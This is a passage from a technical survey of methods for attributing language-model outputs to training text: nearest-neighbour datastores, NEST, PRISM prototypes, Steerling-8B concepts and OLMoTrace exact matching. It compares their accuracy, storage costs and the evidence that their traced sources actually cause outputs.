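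Dividing the data reduced accuracy less than one might expect. On eight kinds of text, most of them largely missing from the network's training data, the datastore lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0, close to the 11.3 of a Pythia model of similar size. With the lookup, the network had lower perplexity than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but on books the lookup closed only 28% of the gap. The comparison somewhat favors the lookup, because each kind of text had its own datastore of up to a billion tokens of the same kind.

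To find the cause of the remaining gap, Min and colleagues swapped in one part of Pythia at a time. Using Pythia's predictions in the mixture helped much more than using its features for the lookup. So features learned from one kind of text seem to work fairly well for finding neighbours in another, which a divided model has to do.

### Copying passages with their sources

Some users may care more about where a model's words come from than about their probabilities. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEST, which copies whole phrases from stored text and records the source of each. NEST first retrieves 40 relevant passages, then searches for neighbours only among the tokens in those passages. When the closest neighbour stands out clearly from the rest, NEST gives the lookup a larger share in its mixture with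 the network's predictions and proposes the words that follow that neighbour in the source. It keeps those words for as long as they are likely enough under the mixture.

With Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, NEST took between 33% and 95.5% of its tokens from the stored text, depending on the model, the task and the settings. When the largest model wrote short biographies, 58.6% of the tokens came from the stored text, in stretches of seven tokens on average. Because NEST can accept several tokens at once, it generated text 1.8 times as fast as the network alone.

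These percentages count copied tokens, so we can't compare them with the 25% in the Australian example. The network might have produced many of the same words without the lookup. The stored text was also a copy of Wikipedia or a collection of legal documents, not Llama 2's training data. A recorded source therefore shows where a phrase appears, which is enough to check a claim or credit a writer, but it doesn't show how the network came to assign the phrase a high probability.

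Copying text with NEST raised the largest model's score for factual accuracy in the biographies from 34.2 to 41.6. The score rose to 52.9 when Li and colleagues instead put retrieved passages into the prompt, but that simpler method gives no source for individual words.

*TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour datastore only for attribution. It divides the credit for a token among the stored cases using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a case to every subset of the others.

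### Where lookup makes predictions worse

Lower perplexity does not always make a model more useful. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added lookup to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One datastore held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the datastore matched the test text and rose otherwise. Lookup often helped with simple classification, such as telling whether a review was positive, but scores mostly dropped on questions that needed reasoning.

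The table gives Llama 3's percentage scores on three sets of questions. For the last column, Geng and colleagues added the test questions and their answers to the datastore, so the correct answer was always among the neighbours.

| Questions | Network alone | With the first datastore | With the answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| Queries from a search engine | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
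| Questions that combine several facts | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |

On the last two sets, the model failed more than half the time even when its input contained the answer. Better search would help a great deal, but it would not fix these failures.

Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered "Tesco" without lookup. With lookup it answered "Asda", because a neighbour came from a stored sentence in which "Asda" followed "Supermarket giant". Another question asked for the total number of instruments in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbours were positions in unrelated problems where a number came next, and lookup changed the answer from the correct 11 to 10. Although lookup caused these errors, an engineer can trace them to particular sentences, which is an advantage over an ordinary network.

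Errors can also build up over a long text. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that lookup can harm open-ended writing while lowering perplexity. Studies also disagree about which tokens benefit. Khandelwal and colleagues saw the clearest gains on rare names and facts, but *kNNProxy* (2026) cites later evidence that the gains are mostly on frequent tokens. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that a datastore contains each token as often as the underlying text does, so a search has few positions to find for a rare token.

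### Scale and cost

The datastores in these experiments are far smaller than the text used to train a modern language model. The largest, from 2019, had about 3 billion positions. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) still ran its lookups with small models, GPT-2 versions with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Storage is one reason. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) gives the size of an uncompressed datastore as two bytes per feature plus four bytes for each position. For a trillion positions, that is about 8 petabytes, the same as for refitting a language model's last layer. A keyword index of the same text, including the text itself, would take under 4 terabytes. With compression, Geng and colleagues' larger datastore took 44 gigabytes, or about 72 bytes per position. At that rate, a trillion positions would take about 72 terabytes. Compression makes the distances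 less accurate, however. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, using compressed features to compute the weights raised perplexity from 16.06 to 16.5.

The model also has to search the datastore for every token. In 2019, searching 103 million positions took about 6 milliseconds per token. Min and colleagues found that larger datastores and more precise searches gave better predictions but slowed the model further.

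Several groups have responded by training a second network to imitate the lookup and then dropping the datastore. *MLP Memory* (2025), *Memory Decoder* and *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) all do this. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) applies the method to the Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia. For each position, it saves the tokens the lookup proposed, about 65 on average, and their probabilities, but not the stored positions they came from. The second network keeps some of the gain in accuracy but provides no attribution to training text.

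It's unclear how much a far larger datastore would help. Khandelwal and colleagues and Min and colleagues both found steady gains up to the largest size they tried. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which studies retrieval more generally, found that the gains level off early. A datastore with as many tokens as the model had parameters typically gave 91% of the largest gain. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) describes gains from a retrieval datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, but adds that a fair comparison must also account for indexing, storage and search.

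### What would show that lookup can do most of the work

The traced share averages λ, the mixing share, so lookup supplies most of a model's predictions only if λ is above one half. Khandelwal and colleagues found a best value of 0.65, but for a network trained on Wikipedia and tested on books, which it predicted poorly on its own. Geng and colleagues used stronger networks, and their best values with the first datastore included 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Mistral. When they tuned λ directly on two of the question sets, it fell almost to zero. So far, better networks have gained less from lookup.

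That might change if the network learned to rely on lookup from the start. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters that can copy a token from an earlier position. For each token, the network sets how much of the prediction comes from copying. These models predicted better than ordinary ones at every size, with about 3% more computation. They copy from the prompt rather than from a training corpus, but Godey and Artzi name external corpora as a next step.

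A convincing test would train a model in this way on one body of text and give it a datastore of separate text, so that deletions are exact. The mixing share would have to average more than one half while the model matched an ordinary one of the same size on mathematics, programming and long answers. Good perplexity alone would not be enough, given Geng and colleagues' results.

The experimenters would also need to show that the traced positions matter. A lookup can supply "the" or a closing bracket, which the network would have predicted anyway, so they should report the traced share separately for tokens to which the network alone assigns a low probability. They could also delete the few positions with the most weight, generate the answers again and measure how often the answers change. If the answers stay the same because thousands of other positions support the same token, the weights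 are still exact, but a short list of sources would explain little.

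## Prototype models and text matching as ways to trace language-model outputs

Nearest-neighbour language models search stored text for every token they generate. PRISM, Steerling-8B and OLMoTrace trace outputs to training text without using stored tokens to make predictions. PRISM and Steerling-8B divide each prediction exactly among internal components, but have to estimate which training texts contributed to it. OLMoTrace finds exact copies of a model's wording in its training data, but doesn't show whether those copies affected the output.

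### Predictions as sums of prototypes

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which changes only the last stage of an ordinary transformer. PRISM compares the learned features with a bank of learned prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length, before the output layer converts the features into a score for each token. The largest models have 16,384 prototypes.

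The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two lists and ignores their size. PRISM sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest ones (32 in the largest models) as activations. It then multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results to approximate the features. Whatever this sum misses is the residual. Because the output layer is linear,

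score of a token = sum over active prototypes of (activation × prototype's score for the token) + residual's score for the token

Suppose the features are (3, 4) and the two prototypes are (5, 0) and (0, 4). The activations are 0.6 and 0.8, so the prototypes contribute (3, 0) and (0, 3.2), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). The output layer scores "help" as the first feature plus half the second, and "glue" as the second feature minus half the first.

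| | "help" | "glue" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Prototype 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The activations are never negative, but a prototype can still lower a token's score. As with representer values, the contributions add up to a token's score, not its probability. If "help" and "glue" were the only two tokens, "help" would have a probability of 92%. Removing prototype 2 would raise that to 98%, even though the prototype adds 1.6 to the score of "help", because it adds twice as much to the score of "glue".

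The sum would be exact for any set of prototypes, even random ones, because the residual is whatever the prototypes leave out. A useful explanation also needs a small residual and prototypes that correspond to recognisable groups of training text. Ley and colleagues therefore add three terms to the usual next-token loss. The first penalises large residuals, the second pulls each prototype towards the most similar token position in the current batch, and the third pulls each position towards its most similar prototype. Each prototype should end up near the centre of a group of similar contexts rather than copy a single training case.

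They examined a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. One story breaks off after "it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for set phrases favours "bit", one for practical action favours "help", and a third favours "love" and "care". Removing all the prototypes raised the model's loss by 8.08, from 1.25, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual also matters, since a rise of 0.64 nearly doubles the perplexity.

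Removing the second and third terms hardly changed the model's accuracy, but a measure of how close the prototypes lie to real text fell from 0.99 to 0.18. Adding prototypes to a trained model raised this measure to at most 0.47, so a developer who wants prototypes close to real text has to train the model from scratch.

### What prototypes cost in accuracy

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard tests.

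| Parameters | Training text | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | Educational web pages | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million | Educational web pages | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million | Educational web pages | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion | Educational web pages | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| 1.6 billion | Web pages, code and science | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM was never more than 2.5 points behind. The gap closes for the larger model in the fourth row, but size may not be the reason, because that model also had twice as many prototypes as the smaller ones and used far fewer of them at a time. PRISM's perplexity was higher in every row.

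With the mixed text in the last row, PRISM needed 50 billion training tokens to reach 49.75%, about what the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. No ordinary model in the comparison was trained on more than 10 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the gap grows or shrinks with further training. At the largest size, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the number of parameters and slow training by about 3%.

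### From prototypes to training text

The exact sum traces an output only as far as the prototypes. To trace it further, to training text, Ley and colleagues use an influence function that covers only the prototypes. They hold the hidden layers, activations and residual fixed, then estimate how giving a training position more weight would shift the prototypes and how that shift would change the loss on the query.

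Each position activates only a few prototypes, so a short record of it is enough for this calculation. The record holds the active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a summary of the prototypes' prediction. With these records saved, tracing an output doesn't require running the model on the training text again. On the same graphics processor, tracing with saved records was 470 times faster per query than the influence method EK-FAC. Without them, it was only about twice as fast.

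The records take up a lot of space. A position has 32 active prototypes at four bytes each, so it needs at least 128 bytes, or about 6 terabytes for 50 billion tokens and 128 terabytes for a trillion. The records are nearly twice the size of a compressed nearest-neighbour datastore, but PRISM has the advantage of using them only to trace an output, not to generate one.

There is little evidence so far on how accurate the estimates are. Ley and colleagues tested them on the children's-story model with five query contexts. The fast scores kept about 80% of the training sequences that a slower version of the same calculation placed in its top 5%. This shows that the fast scores approximate the slower ones well, but not that the slower ones are accurate. The rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, which Ley and colleagues treat as a strong reference but not as ground truth.

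Agreement with EK-FAC means more if EK-FAC itself predicts the effects of retraining. It did not do so reliably in Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that it did much better for models trained from scratch. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its effect on 15 points of grammar. For one of these, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself".

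For each point, they set aside the sentences containing the construction itself. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. For all 15 points and all five models, this reduced accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

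EK-FAC can therefore find large groups of sentences that matter in training from scratch, at least for small models trained on 40 passes through their data. The result does not show that any single sentence's score is accurate. It also supports PRISM's estimates only indirectly, because the two methods' rankings overlap.

Ley and colleagues tested whether the prototypes affect what the model writes. They used keywords to flag 86 prototypes related to sexual content, then multiplied those prototypes' contributions by five and subtracted the result from the token scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the rating for writing quality stayed at 1.0. Subtracting the contributions once would already cancel them, so subtracting five times as much pushes the model away from such content, though Ley and colleagues describe this as effectively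 removing the impact of subsets of the data. The flagged texts also helped train the hidden layers, which the subtraction leaves unchanged. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can change the hidden layers and call retraining studies an important next step.

### Steerling-8B: exact concepts and a similarity search

Guide Labs, the company where much of the PRISM work took place, has also built Steerling-8B, a larger model with a different kind of component (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). It has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right.

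Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its features into concepts with labels that people can understand, unlabelled concepts, and a residual that holds whatever is left. The labelled concepts range from broad themes such as sports to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting. The model learns the much larger set of unlabelled concepts by itself. A token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from all three parts. After the last stage of training, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together supplied 89% of the total size of the contributions, and the residual supplied the rest.

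A concept is not a training case, so Steerling-8B uses a separate method to find training text. Madsen and colleagues split the training corpus into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate embedding model to convert each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling-8B generates a chunk, the system averages the model's 4,096 features over it. A small network, the learned projection, converts the average into 1,024 numbers, and a search returns the training chunks with the most similar lists.

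Madsen and colleagues call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They define this kind of attribution as finding similar training examples and make no claim about what would happen if those examples were missing.

To test the search, they took 1,000 chunks from the index and searched for each one. The chunk itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The index stores each chunk's list in 64 bytes instead of 4,096, and the test shows that this compression loses little information. It does not test whether the chunks found for a new output influenced it.

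The results may also not reflect how the model produced its output. Madsen and colleagues trained the projection to reproduce the embedding model's list for the same piece of text. The better it does this, the closer the results come to what the embedding model would find from the text alone, whichever language model wrote it. A perfect projection would return the same chunks for a sentence whether a model copied it from memory or worked it out.

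Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity scores should reflect the model's actual representation. They note that using the same encoder for prediction and search guarantees this. Steerling-8B's search compares lists from a different model, so the guarantee does not apply.

Steerling-8B is less accurate than the best open models of its size from 2024, though it trained on much less data. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 27.9% for Llama 2 and 55.4% for Llama 3. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of the amount of training.

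### How OLMoTrace finds exact matches

OLMoTrace works with any kind of language model, as long as whoever runs the tool has access to the model's full training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest OLMo model, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data.

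The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the dictionary order of the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To find the longest match for "the cat slept", the program works out where this text would go in the list. It would go between entries 5 and 6, and one of these neighbours must share the longest beginning with it. Here that is entry 5, and the match is "the cat". Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so a trillion entries take only about 40 steps.

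OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of a response in parallel. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one or runs past the end of a sentence. It then keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of tokens, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 matches for a response of 458 tokens. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the response as the query.

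In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per response. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processor. A language model judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the topic of the response.

### Why a match is not a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that users should not read the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is correct. In one of their examples, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds web pages with exactly the same words. The model may have learned this fact from many other pages that word it differently, in which case deleting the matching pages from the training data might not change the output.

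The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for memorised 50-token passages, where a model given the first 25 tokens produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

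Near-copies and shorter fragments explained many of the remaining completions. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. The result partly supports text matching, because the models stopped completing most of the passages once the exact copies were gone. A long match is reasonable evidence that the model learned from that passage or something very like it, but much weaker evidence that it learned from a particular document. OLMoTrace's matches cannot cross the end of a sentence, so most of them are probably much shorter than 50 tokens and provide even weaker evidence.

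*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with an OLMo model of about 1 billion parameters. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text, which appear in so many documents that it makes little sense to name one as the source.

Text matching can also miss training text that influences a model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on specially constructed data that shared no sequence of a chosen length with a target text, and the models still learned to complete that text. This can happen without special data too. In the grammar experiments, sentences containing the construction being tested made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Deleting sentences that BM25 had picked for their shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less than deleting those that EK-FAC had picked. Dai and colleagues conclude that shared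 words alone do not imply causal importance. They did not test exact matches, but OLMoTrace also ranks its documents by shared words.

Text matching can miss even a direct source if the text has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. In excerpts of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. On these longer excerpts, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's.

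### Comparison with forest weights

| | What adds up exactly | Link to training text | Evidence on removal effects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest weights | Weights × labels give the prediction | Exact, from the leaves | Can be badly wrong if cuts move | Very low |
| PRISM | Prototypes and residual give the token's score | Influence estimate | Overlap with EK-FAC, no retraining | New model, and a record of every position |
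| Steerling-8B | Concepts and residual give the token's score | Similarity search | None, and no claim of influence | New model, and an index of 808 gigabytes |
| OLMoTrace | Nothing | Exact match of wording | Deletion tests on memorised passages | Up to 40 terabytes of disk space |

Only the forest's exact sum has one term per training case. PRISM's sum has terms for prototypes instead, and the training text's effect on those prototypes is only estimated. The sum therefore can't show how a prediction would change if one token in the training text were different, even with the hidden layers fixed. OLMoTrace doesn't assign shares of an output to training text.

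PRISM would be the easiest to test, since retraining a model of children's stories takes little compute. Researchers could delete the sequences that PRISM ranks highest for a query, retrain with several random seeds and measure how much the loss on that query rises. The rise should be close to the estimate and larger than after deleting the same number of sequences chosen at random or by BM25. They would have to compare outputs rather than prototypes, because a retrained model may group its training text differently. To test the claim that suppressing prototypes removes the impact of data, they could train a model without the texts closest to the flagged prototypes and compare its outputs with those of the original model when those prototypes are suppressed.

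Steerling-8B's search needs to pass a retraining test only if someone wants to use its results as evidence of influence. The test could use a smaller model of the same design. Researchers would retrain it once without the chunks that the search returns for an output, and once without the chunks that the embedding model finds from the output's text alone. If both deletions have the same effect, the language model's own features add nothing to the search.

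To test OLMoTrace, researchers would have to delete every copy of a matching phrase from the training data, not just the ten or fewer that the tool displays, and retrain the model. They would then check how much less likely the retrained model is to write the phrase in response to the same prompt. They would also need to compare it with models retrained on the full data with new random seeds, since some phrases will disappear by chance. Repeating the test with near-copies deleted as well would show how much of the effect depends on the exact wording.
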